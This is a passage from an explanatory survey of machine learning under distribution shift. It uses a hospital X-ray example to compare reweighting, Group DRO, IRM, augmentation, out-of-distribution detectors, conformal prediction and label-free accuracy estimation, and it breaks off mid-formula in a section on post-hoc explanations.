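The method assumes covariate shift, in which $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Training cases occur with probability $p_{\text{train}}(x)$, which cancels the denominator of the weights, so the weighted average estimates the expected loss in use.

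If intensive-care patients make up 5% of cases at the first hospital and 50% at the second, importance weighting gives each of them a weight of 10 and every other patient a weight of about 0.53. In a training set of 1,000, the 50 intensive-care patients then carry half the total weight. The estimate becomes about as noisy as one from 190 equally weighted cases, by the standard formula $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$. If the first hospital had no intensive-care patients, there would be none to weight, so importance weighting cannot help with kinds of input that are absent from the training data.

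Weighting doesn't remove the shortcut in the worked example either. When the shadow and the mark conflict at the first hospital, the mark is right 68% of the time. Weighting makes those cases count for more, but cases with the same input get the same weight, so following the mark is still the best rule for them.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) sorts the training cases into groups and minimises the loss on whichever group has the largest:

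$$\min_f \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x), y) \mid \text{group } g\big].$$

Suppose the developer again groups the cases by whether the mark agrees with the label. The largest group error is 100% for the mark model and 10% for the shadow model, so group DRO selects the shadow model, even though its accuracy at the first hospital is five points lower. If the second hospital differs only in the proportions of these groups, the expected loss there cannot exceed the largest group loss.

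The developer needs a group label for every training case, so someone must have suspected the mark and recorded it. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, who introduced the method for neural networks in 2019, reported gains of 10 to 40 percentage points in worst-group accuracy on three tasks, including Waterbirds. The gains required stopping training early or penalising large parameters more heavily than usual. Otherwise, a large network can fit every training case, which brings the loss on every group close to zero and leaves almost no difference between groups for the method to correct.

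### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a classifier is usually a linear formula applied to the activations $h(x)$ of the layer before it. In last-layer retraining, the developer keeps the rest of the network fixed and fits only that formula again, on a small set in which the groups are equally common:

$$\min_{w} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{balanced set}} \ell\big(w \cdot h(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

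In the balanced set, the mark agrees with the label half the time, so it doesn't help predict the label and the new formula has to use the shadow. This works only if the activations already contain the shadow, even though the original last layer gave it little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson found in 2022 that activations often contain such features. Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from about 75% to about 93%. The method takes little compute, but building the balanced set again requires group labels.

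### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs to know only which hospital, or "environment", each training case came from. It splits the model into a representation $\phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which predicts from those features. In the definition from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), one classifier must be optimal in every training environment at once:

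$$\min_{\phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \phi) \ \text{ for every } e,$$

where $R^e$ is the expected loss in environment $e$.

Suppose the developer trains on data from two hospitals, and the mark agrees with the label in 95% of cases at one and 80% at the other. A classifier that sees only the mark should report a probability of 95% at the first and 80% at the second, so no single classifier is optimal at both. The shadow agrees with the label in 90% of cases at both hospitals, so a representation that keeps only the shadow satisfies the constraint. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) points out that the constraint conflicts with the usual goal of training, because a model that only has to minimise error in the training environments should use every available correlation, including the spurious ones.

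Two hospitals were enough here because there was only one spurious feature. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that, in a linear model, IRM recovers the right predictor if there are more environments than dimensions in the spurious features. A developer whose X-rays have 50 spurious dimensions would therefore need data from at least 51 hospitals. With fewer environments, a classifier that uses only spurious features can have a lower training loss than the right one, and its accuracy falls almost to zero when those features' correlations with the label reverse.

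IRM can also fail when there are enough environments. Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits in which colour agrees with the label in 90% of cases in one environment, 80% in a second and 10% in a third. The digit's shape agrees with the label in 75% of cases in every environment. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that models trained on the first two environments scored 21.1% on the third with ERM, 21.2% with Group DRO and 21.5% with IRM. These scores are far below random guessing, so all three models had learned to use colour.

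### Data augmentation

In data augmentation, the developer trains on altered copies of each example with the label unchanged:

$$\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\ell(f(T(x_i)), y_i)\big],$$

where $T$ is a randomly chosen alteration, such as a crop or a change of contrast. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, describe augmentation as a way of removing features. If the developer pastes the scanner's mark onto random X-rays and erases it from others, it no longer predicts pneumonia. She has to know about the mark, but she doesn't need a label for each image.

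Data augmentation relies on the assumption that altering an input leaves its correct label unchanged. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of random colour changes, which are harmless for many objects but change the meaning of a traffic light. Similarly, a strong change of contrast might erase a faint shadow from an X-ray.

Generic augmentation gives modest gains. Mixup, for instance, trains on blends of two examples and their labels. On four image domains in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026), it scored 80.2%, compared with 78.6% for ERM, 79.1% for IRM and 77.9% for Group DRO.

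### DomainBed

Before 2020, researchers often compared a new method with weak versions of ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had co-written the original IRM paper, built a common test called DomainBed to make the comparison fair. It contains seven image datasets, each divided into domains. One of them, PACS, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. For each dataset, the researchers used each method to train models on all domains but one, then tested them on the one left out.

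The researchers tested every method with the same network designs and augmentations, and with 20 random settings of its hyperparameters, the choices a developer makes before training. The study required training 45,900 networks. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on the domains left out of training. CORAL matches the mean and covariance of a network's features across domains. In all but the last column, the researchers chose settings by accuracy on held-out cases from the training domains.

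| Method | PACS | DomainNet | Average of seven datasets | Colored MNIST | Colored MNIST, settings chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.7 | 41.2 | 67.0 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 84.4 | 35.7 | 66.0 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| Group DRO | 84.1 | 33.7 | 65.5 | 52.0 | 61.2 |
| Mixup | 84.3 | 39.6 | 67.1 | 51.9 | 58.4 |
| CORAL | 86.0 | 41.8 | 67.2 | 51.7 | 57.6 |

None of the eight specialised methods beat ERM's average by more than one point, regardless of how the researchers chose the settings. Their ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where they made that comparison. They suspect this was due to a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning, and note that other methods might improve with the same changes.

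The last two columns show why IRM failed on Colored MNIST. Some of its settings reduced the model's use of colour and gained almost 12 points over ERM. But colour predicts the label better than shape does in most of the training data, so a developer who chooses settings by held-out accuracy will reject them. To find them, she needs labelled data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore call a method incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing its settings.

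Group DRO's poor result on DomainBed is compatible with its large gains on Waterbirds, because the groups were defined differently. DomainBed's groups were whole domains, such as all the cartoons, while those on Waterbirds were combinations of bird type and background, which separate out the images whose background is misleading.

### Later comparisons

More recent results are mostly similar. On four DomainBed datasets, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists ERM at 59.8%, IRM at 52.2% and the best specialised method for the same network at 61.9%. Replacing the network with a small vision transformer, which processes an image in patches, also brought ERM to 61.9%. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports a method that beats ERM on all five of DomainBed's real datasets, but with settings chosen on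 the test domain.

The largest newer replication covers models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks and concluded that specialised methods improve only marginally on ERM. But the lead of the best method over ERM depended on the task. It was one point at judging sentiment, about five at recognising actions in kitchens and more than eight at diagnosing motor faults. The method with the best average in two of the four kitchen comparisons came last on the motors, slightly below ERM, so a developer could not have known from one task which method to use on another.

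### Why the gains are small

Vuong and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing conditions that are necessary for good performance in every domain from conditions that would guarantee it. The two necessary conditions are that the model is as accurate as possible on every training domain and that its representation keeps all the information about the stable features. A guarantee requires more, such as training domains that cover every combination of stable and spurious features. A developer with three or four domains can't verify this, and a method that tries to achieve the guarantee may violate one of the necessary conditions.

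Some methods force a network's features to have the same distribution in every domain. Suppose a model is trained on X-rays from two hospitals, and 5% of patients have pneumonia at one and 30% at the other. If its features have the same distribution at both, the model flags the same share of patients at each. Its error rates at the two hospitals must then add up to at least 25 percentage points, however clear the X-rays are.

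Vuong and colleagues also tested a penalty on the amount of information a representation keeps. When they raised the penalty from 1 to 100, average accuracy on PACS fell from 88.1% to 75.8%, and accuracy on sketches fell from 82.6% to 44.1%. The penalty probably removed information about shape, which sketches depend on.

Averaging a network's parameters over many points in one training run works better. In Vuong and colleagues' results on five datasets, this method, called SWAD, scored 66.9%, compared with 63.3% for ERM. Adding IRM to SWAD lowered the score to 65.4%. Their intuition, which they don't prove, is that different versions of a network pick up different features, so the average is less likely to miss the stable ones. Combining separately trained models also beats ERM, but the versions tested in *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) combined 18 models.

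Vuong and colleagues' own method, which aligns features only among inputs with similar predictions, scored 64.6% alone and 67.9% with SWAD. Without SWAD, it did worse than IRM on one dataset and very slightly worse than ERM on another, although they write that it beats the baselines on every dataset. Their results therefore support weight averaging more strongly than they support the new method.

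### Large learning rates

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that higher rates made networks rely less on shortcuts, up to the point where training broke down. They tested networks on a version of Colored MNIST in which colour no longer predicted the label in the test data. Test accuracy at the best learning rate was about 4 percentage points higher than at the worst for a simple network, 23 for ResNet-18 and 31 for ResNet-50. Higher rates also helped a transformer on two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA.

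Their explanation is that a network learns the easy shortcut first and misclassifies the cases that contradict it. A large learning rate makes the network's outputs grow quickly, so it makes these errors with very high confidence. Suppose 5% of cases contradict the shortcut. For two classes, the usual loss on a case is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is how far the correct class's score exceeds the other's. If $m$ is 2 for the correct answers and −2 for the errors, the 5% produce about 47% of the total loss. If the scores grow until $m$ is 6 and −6, they produce about 99%. Training then concentrates on the cases that Group DRO would have emphasised, without needing group labels.

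These gaps are between the best and worst learning rates, so a developer who already tunes the learning rate would gain less. The analysis also assumes that the stable feature predicts the training labels perfectly. In the hospital example, the shadow predicts the wrong label in 10% of cases, and a network trained this way might memorise exceptions instead of learning to use the shadow.

### Adversarial training

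In adversarial training, the developer trains on inputs altered to raise the model's loss:

$$\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(f(x_i + \delta), y_i).$$

Earlier work found that training on adversarially perturbed data can increase reliance on spurious features. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, examined when this happens. They generated data with one stable and one spurious feature, and varied how strongly the spurious feature was associated with the label and how cleanly each feature separated the two classes. They fitted a linear classifier to the original data and a second classifier to data altered to mislead the first, then compared the two on data where the spurious feature did not predict the label.

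The results depended on the type of alteration. With a separate limit on the change to each feature ($\ell_\infty$), the second classifier often did better on moderately biased data. On heavily biased data, it did better only if the stable feature was easier to separate than the spurious one. If the spurious feature was easier to separate and the bias was severe, either this limit or one on the overall size of the change ($\ell_2$) could make the classifier worse. Standard adversarial training, which alters the data again at every step, gave similar results.

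A blurry shadow paired with a crisp mark that agrees with the label in 95% of cases resembles the harmful combination. But the experiments used linear classifiers on data with two features, and the researchers note that nobody has a good way to measure how separable the features of real images are.

### Pretraining data

The choice of pretrained network often affects accuracy more than the choice of training objective. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a linear classifier trained in the ordinary way reached 87.6% accuracy on PACS with a small DINOv2 network, which was pretrained on images without captions, and 98.6% with the largest CLIP network. A special objective that also used a description of each domain raised the DINOv2 result by 1.4 points but did not improve the CLIP result.

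*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports larger gains for its own objective, averaging between 2 and 4 points on three datasets, when the pretrained network stayed fixed. When the researchers trained the whole network and tested it on photographs, the gain disappeared, with their method scoring 95.0% and ERM 95.1%. This was one test on images similar to the pretraining data, so the objective may still help on images less like that data.

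Pretrained networks differ in size and training objective as well as in data, so these comparisons alone can't show that the data are responsible. To separate the possible causes, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) varied the training set's size and diversity, the use of captions in training and in testing, and the loss function in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. The training set's diversity was the main cause of CLIP's robustness, and the other factors contributed little or nothing.

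Diverse training data may make fewer inputs out-of-distribution without improving a model's ability to handle unfamiliar ones. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this in 2023 by removing the training images most similar to the test images, and CLIP's overall performance stayed high. In 2024 they removed whole styles, for example by training CLIP only on natural images and testing it on drawings and other renditions, and found that examples of the missing style explained a significant part of CLIP's usual performance. Son and colleagues' attempt to make CLIP forget DomainNet, described in the previous section, suggests the same, though it also damaged the model more generally.

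Training on diverse data seems to help a network classify new images in styles it has seen, but to help much less with styles missing from the data. A network trained on many sketches is better at classifying sketches, but its accuracy on them is weak evidence of how well it will classify X-rays from a new scanner. The survey *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025) reports that even vision-language models with all their parameters retrained reach only around 60% accuracy on large shifts.

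### Agents with tools

All these methods change the model, but Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that some inputs need information or computation that no practical change to the model's parameters can supply. For instance, a model's training data can't cover later events, but the model can look them up. They propose agents that identify what is unfamiliar about an input, choose a response such as searching, calculating or asking a human, and check the result.

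Their formal argument compares sets of inputs. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the inputs the model can handle after any feasible adjustment, and $\mathcal{R}^{\text{ext}}$ the inputs for which some sequence of tool calls would succeed. An agent can then reach

$$\mathcal{R}^{\text{agent}} = \mathcal{R} \cup \mathcal{R}^{\text{ext}},$$

which is larger than $\mathcal{R}$ whenever the tools add something the model lacks. The paper acknowledges that this is true by definition.

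The hospital example gives the argument some support. The same shadow meant a much higher chance of pneumonia at the second hospital because the disease was more common there. An agent that looked up the second hospital's pneumonia rate could correct its estimate with Bayes' rule, and training at the first hospital would not have revealed that rate. The scanner's mark is a harder case because the agent would first have to suspect that the mark was influencing its answer.

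The union also counts every input that some sequence of calls would solve, even if the agent doesn't find it. Suppose a model is right in 80% of cases and a tool is right in 90% of the cases sent to it. If the model sends half of its errors and a tenth of its correct answers to the tool, accuracy rises to 88.2%. If it sends a tenth of each, accuracy is 81.0%. Models under shift are often confidently wrong, like the text detectors in the previous section, so an agent that used its confidence to decide when to call the tool would seldom call it when it needed to.

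The paper has no experiments of its own. It cites gains from search, tools and self-checking, but says that many of the systems behind those gains don't fully meet its definition of an agent. It also acknowledges that tools introduce new failures, such as retrieving the wrong document, and argues that people can inspect the document. That helps only if someone inspects it before the agent acts. Giving a model tools can itself be a distribution shift, as in Gupta and colleagues' tests of refusals.

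## Can a system tell when its predictions no longer hold?

If a developer can't keep a model accurate at a new hospital, she can still try to make the system detect the problem and leave some patients to a doctor. Researchers call this abstention or selective classification. The system computes a score for each input and withholds its prediction if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold.

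Abstention helps only if the score picks out the cases the model gets wrong. Suppose a model is wrong about 20 of 100 patients and passes 20 patients to the doctor. If those 20 patients include 10 of its errors, its error rate on the other 80 falls to 12.5%. If the score is unrelated to its errors, the 20 patients include about 4 of them, and the error rate stays at about 20%.

### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

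*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) divides OOD detectors into those that change how a model is trained and those that score the outputs or activations of a finished classifier. The classifier's last layer gives each class $y$ a number $f_y(x)$, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability, in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016):

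$$s(x) = \max_y \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f_{y'}(x)}}.$$

The system flags an input if this probability is below the threshold. This method fails when a model is confident about an unfamiliar input, and Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that the probability is misleading on its own. *Igeood* (2022) attributes this overconfidence to softmax probabilities, which tend to concentrate on one class. The overconfident text detectors described earlier had the same weakness.

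The energy score uses the total size of the logits:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_y e^{f_y(x)}.$$

High energy marks an input as unfamiliar. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 10 and 4 give the same maximum probability as logits of 6 and 0, about 99.8%. Their energies are about −10 and −6, so a threshold between these values would flag only the input with logits of 6 and 0. But an unfamiliar input can produce a large logit, and then its energy is low. *CORE* (2026) identifies such confident mistakes as cases that scores based on logits miss.

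The Mahalanobis distance uses the activations $h$ of the layer before the logits. The developer computes the average activations $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ in the training data and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how far activations usually spread in each direction. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class, measured relative to that spread:

$$M(x) = \min_c\, (h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c).$$

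This score fails if an unfamiliar input produces ordinary activations. A network trained only to find pneumonia might discard all information about the ribs, and the detector would then score an X-ray with a strange rib fracture as normal. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) explains that only a few dimensions of the activations are useful for detection, and that a model usually can't identify them without OOD examples. According to *BootOOD* (2025), scores computed from already trained classifiers often stop improving when the new inputs resemble known classes.

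*CORE* found no score reliably best across network designs and datasets. It therefore adds a confidence score to a score for a separate component of the activations, so that an anomaly in either can trigger detection.

However, a low-confidence prediction or unusual activations are not the same as a change of distribution. A faint shadow on an X-ray from the first hospital may leave the model unsure, even though the image is in-distribution. The mark model is much less accurate at the second hospital, but a detector that examines one X-ray at a time would find nothing unfamiliar there, because every combination of shadow and scanner's mark also occurred at the first hospital. The developer could notice the shift by comparing many X-rays, since the shadow and the mark conflict far more often at the second hospital, but she would have to measure both.

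### Limits on learning to detect the unknown

An out-of-distribution detector usually learns only from familiar inputs. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) found a condition that any learnable detection problem must satisfy and proved that learning is impossible in several scenarios. They note that some of the assumptions behind these impossibility results may not hold in practice.

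Detecting unfamiliar inputs is difficult partly because they overlap with familiar ones. Suppose a certain kind of X-ray makes up 10% of familiar inputs and 40% of unfamiliar ones. If 5% of all inputs in use are unfamiliar, an X-ray of this kind has about a 17% chance of being unfamiliar, and the detector makes fewer errors by accepting it. If half of all inputs are unfamiliar, the chance is 80%, and the detector should flag it. Developers can't tell from the training data which situation the detector will face.

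Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. Earlier negative results used a strict standard, uniform learnability, which roughly means that the same number of training examples must be enough for every problem of a given type. Several of these results become positive under a weaker standard that lets the number vary with the problem. But a developer who doesn't know which problem she has may still not know whether she has enough data.

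### Conformal prediction

None of the OOD scores limits how often the system will be wrong. Conformal prediction does, provided that new cases resemble the ones used to set it up. It returns a set of labels, and the developer chooses how often that set may miss the correct one. For a target of 10%, she could proceed as follows:

1. She sets aside 99 labelled patients whom the model did not see in training.
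2. For each of them, she computes the error score $s_i = 1 - \hat{p}(y_i \mid x_i)$, where $\hat{p}(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability the model gave to the correct label.
3. She sorts the scores and takes number $\lceil (99+1) \times 0.9 \rceil = 90$, counting from the smallest, as the cutoff $q$.
4. For a new patient, the system returns every label $y$ for which $1 - \hat{p}(y \mid x) \le q$.

If the cutoff is 0.7, the system returns every label with a probability of at least 30%. A patient with a 95% probability of pneumonia gets the single label "pneumonia". A patient with a 60% probability gets both labels, and the doctor has to decide.

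The guarantee requires the 99 calibration patients and the new patient to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely. The new patient's error score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. The returned set contains the correct label if that rank is 90 or lower, which has a 90% probability, or slightly more if there are ties. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, because a poor model returns both labels more often.

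The 10% error rate covers all patients, including those the system passes to the doctor. A set with both labels always contains the correct one, so if 40% of patients get both, all the errors fall on the other 60%. The system is then wrong for about 17% of the patients it decides alone.

### When the guarantee breaks

The guarantee also says nothing about particular groups. Suppose the returned set contains the correct label for 95% of ordinary patients and 45% of intensive-care patients. At a hospital where 90% of patients are ordinary, coverage, the share of sets that contain the correct label, is

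$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.45 = 0.90.$$

The system has met its target. At a hospital with equal numbers of both, coverage is

$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.45 = 0.70.$$

The system now misses the correct label three times as often as the guarantee allows, although its performance on each group has not changed. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) adds that the guarantee can also fail when successive cases are dependent, for example when a robot's next camera image depends on its last action.

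Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a covariate shift. Each calibration patient gets the importance weight $w(x)$ from the previous section, and the cutoff becomes the smallest $q$ for which

$$\sum_{i:\, s_i \le q} w(x_i) \;\ge\; 0.9\,\Big(\sum_{i} w(x_i) + w(x_{\text{new}})\Big).$$

With equal weights, this is again the 90th smallest score. In the example, each intensive-care patient gets a weight of 5 and each ordinary patient a weight of about 0.56. These weights raise the cutoff and bring average coverage back to 90%. The developer has to know the weights or estimate them from unlabelled patients at the second hospital. The correction fails if that hospital defines pneumonia differently.

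She could instead calculate a separate cutoff for each group. This protects both groups without her needing to know the new mix. But she has to know which groups matter, and each one needs enough calibration patients. With a 10% target, a group with fewer than nine is too small to give a cutoff, so the system must return both labels for everyone in it.

Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about the shift. It adjusts the working target $\alpha_t$ after each patient:

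$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(0.1 - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the correct label and 0 if it did not. With $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers the working target by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and a hit raises it by 0.001. These adjustments cancel out when one set in ten misses. If $\alpha_t$ drops to zero or below, the system returns every label and can't miss, so starting from 0.1, the miss rate over 1,000 patients can't exceed about 11.1%, however the data change.

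To apply this rule, the developer needs the correct label soon after each prediction. A hospital that takes weeks to confirm its diagnoses would be correcting for a shift weeks after it began. The 11.1% is also an average over time, so the miss rate may be much higher for one group or in a single week.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Suppose the second hospital has no labels yet, and the developer wants to know how accurate the model is there. With one method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), she uses labelled cases from the first hospital to choose a confidence threshold, so that the share of those cases above it equals the model's accuracy on them. The share of the second hospital's cases above the same threshold is her estimate of the model's accuracy there.

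Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten such methods on 29 out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets, using 1,444 trained models. They measured how well each method ranked the models by true accuracy, using a rank correlation where 1 means the order was exactly right, 0 means the estimates were uninformative, and −1 means the order was reversed. The table includes two other methods that did relatively well overall: Agreement, which uses how often different models give the same answer, and COTT, which compares the model's predictions on new data with the mix of correct labels in the validation data.

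| Test data | What changed | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Methods above 0.7, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial image damage | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| iWildCam | Camera locations | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospitals | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Waterbirds | Only the worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 1 |
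| CheXpert | Only the worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

The methods worked well on artificial damage, which earlier studies had mostly used. They were much less reliable on the chest X-rays in CheXpert, where the researchers tested models only on women who were ill. A developer who used COTT to choose a model there would tend to pick one of the worst.

Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence caused by spurious correlations is responsible. When they tested single categories of PACS images, which had no strong spurious correlation, the methods worked again. The mark model shows how a spurious correlation can cause overconfidence. Its confidence is 95% at both hospitals because the same marks appear at both, so using its average confidence to estimate accuracy would give 95% at the second hospital, where its accuracy is 50%.

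A second model can supply evidence that the first one lacks. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (*Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, 2025) used language models to predict which answers a text classifier would get wrong, then ranked domains by the predicted number of errors. For offensive tweets from 15 American cities, the best predictor's ranking had an average correlation of 0.64 with the true ranking. For Amazon reviews of 15 kinds of product, the best correlation was 0.39, and the predictor that did best on the tweets had a correlation of about zero.

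Rankings were more reliable when accuracy differed more between domains and when the predicted errors matched the classifier's real ones. Accuracy varied less across the product categories (a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points) than across the cities (2.8 points), so small mistakes could easily change the categories' order. These conditions help explain a result afterwards, but a developer without labels can't check either directly.

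Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, estimated a classifier's error rate by combining its predictions with CLIP's and measuring how well the classifier agreed with the combination. Their estimates were off by 6.53 percentage points on average, compared with 6.72 for COTT, the next best method. Their method was the most accurate on only six of 18 test sets, and on handwritten digits it was off by 12.4 points, while a simple comparison of confidences was off by 2.0. When they replaced CLIP's predictions with random ones, the estimates were still off by only 8.10 points on average, which means that much of the method's accuracy doesn't depend on the information in CLIP's predictions.

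### Tracing unfamiliar text with sparse autoencoders

A detector for a language model can also use the model's activations. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer with 25 million parameters on simple machine-written stories with almost no typos. They then trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features, on the same stories. Text with typos was therefore out of distribution for both the transformer and the autoencoders, and the researchers could control how far it departed from the training data.

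As they added typos, the number of active features rose almost steadily, until text with a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more features than clean text. The autoencoder also copied the activations less accurately. They combined both signals in one score:

$$F(h) = \frac{\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{m} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the autoencoder's copy of the activations $h$, $m$ is its median error in training, $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $p_i$ is how often that feature was active in training. The strength of a feature that was active 1% of the time is multiplied by about 4.6, while a feature that was active half the time adds nothing. The researchers call $F$ an energy score, but it is unrelated to the energy score for logits.

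With typos in 20% of words, the score separated altered from clean text with an AUROC of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. The Mahalanobis distance reached 0.76, and entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, reached 0.57. With typos in 80% of words, the AUROCs rose to 0.999, 0.98 and 0.78 respectively. The score also varied with style, averaging 528 on the training stories, 558 on modern poetry and 600 on Shakespeare.

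The researchers turned the score into an alarm by setting a threshold two standard deviations above the average for clean text. The alarm flagged 99.8% of texts with typos in 80% of words and 2.3% of clean ones. They note that the best threshold depends on the kind and strength of the shift, which a developer may not know in advance.

The researchers found a similar rise in active features in Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model. Its accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words in the questions had typos. On a version designed to exclude questions that models might have seen in training, accuracy fell only from 53.7% to 46.3%, even with typos in 75% of words, so some of the first drop may come from disrupted memorisation. In both tests, accuracy was lower on average when more features were active, but the researchers did not test whether the score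 could identify the individual questions Llama would get wrong. The method also doesn't require anyone to understand the features, so an alarm may come without a readable explanation.

### Warnings before a robot fails

Mahato and Ren tried to predict failures by OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. They tested it on five simulated tasks. In 100 episodes with normal images, it succeeded 57 times. When they covered part of each image with a black rectangle, it succeeded 17 times.

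The researchers then trained a probe on OpenVLA's activations to recognise when a failure was close. In failed episodes with the black rectangle, it separated the last 15 steps before the failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. A comparison method that slightly altered the image and measured how much the robot's actions varied scored 0.496, no better than chance. The same probe scored 0.689 on episodes where the researchers shifted the image instead of covering it. Changing the colours caused no failures in 100 episodes, so an OOD detector that flagged the change would have stopped the robot unnecessarily.

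Even with normal images, the probe issued an average of 3.32 separate warnings per episode. The researchers had set the threshold so that 5% of scores from normal runs exceeded it, but an episode contains many steps, so even a low rate of warnings per step produces several per episode. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA often fails with normal images too.

The 0.972 figure may also overstate how well the probe would work on new episodes. Its training and test episodes shared tasks, starting positions and a random seed, so it may have detected familiar situations rather than signs of coming failure. Mahato and Ren therefore claim only that the activations contain information associated with failure in these recorded runs.

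They also did not test a way to hand over control safely. When a diagnostic system abstains, the doctor can take over, but a robot that stops while holding an object still needs a person or another validated controller to finish the task.

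## Why build interpretability in instead of explaining a model afterwards?

An OOD detector may alert the doctor to an unusual X-ray, but the alert doesn't reveal whether the model's answer came from the shadow or from the scanner's mark. To find out, she needs either a model she can read or a post-hoc explanation of one she can't. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for readable models in areas such as medicine, bail and parole. A black box, in her sense, is a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. Her argument runs as follows:

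1. An explanation that always agreed with a black box could replace it, so a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong.
2. In high-stakes decisions, a wrong explanation misleads the people who rely on it.
3. For many of these decisions, an interpretable model is about as accurate as a black box.
4. People should therefore use the interpretable model.

### Must a separate explanation be wrong?

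Rudin treats an explanation as a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of the first one's behaviour. A simple second model that agreed with a black box on every input could replace it. If the second model agrees on only 90% of patients, its explanation is wrong for one patient in ten, and the doctor can't tell which patients those are.

A second model can agree with the first almost everywhere and still be unfaithful to it, because it can use a feature that the first does not. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS's scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race at all, beyond race's correlations with age and criminal history.

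An explanation can also be true without being able to replace the model. "This patient's score would be one point lower if she were 60" may be exactly right, but it can't be used to score the next patient. Many post-hoc explanations are partial statements of this kind. Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong doesn't apply to them, and she suggests calling them summaries of predictions.

### LIME, Shapley values and saliency maps

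Suppose a patient's X-ray has both the shadow and the scanner's mark, and the model gives a 90% probability of pneumonia. Many post-hoc methods run the model on altered copies of the input:

| Shadow | Mark | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 90% |
| Present | Absent | 40% |
| Absent | Present | 30% |
| Absent | Absent | 10% |

LIME fits its linear formula to these outputs by minimising

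$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - \beta_0 - \beta_1 z_1 - \beta_2 z_2\big)^2,$$

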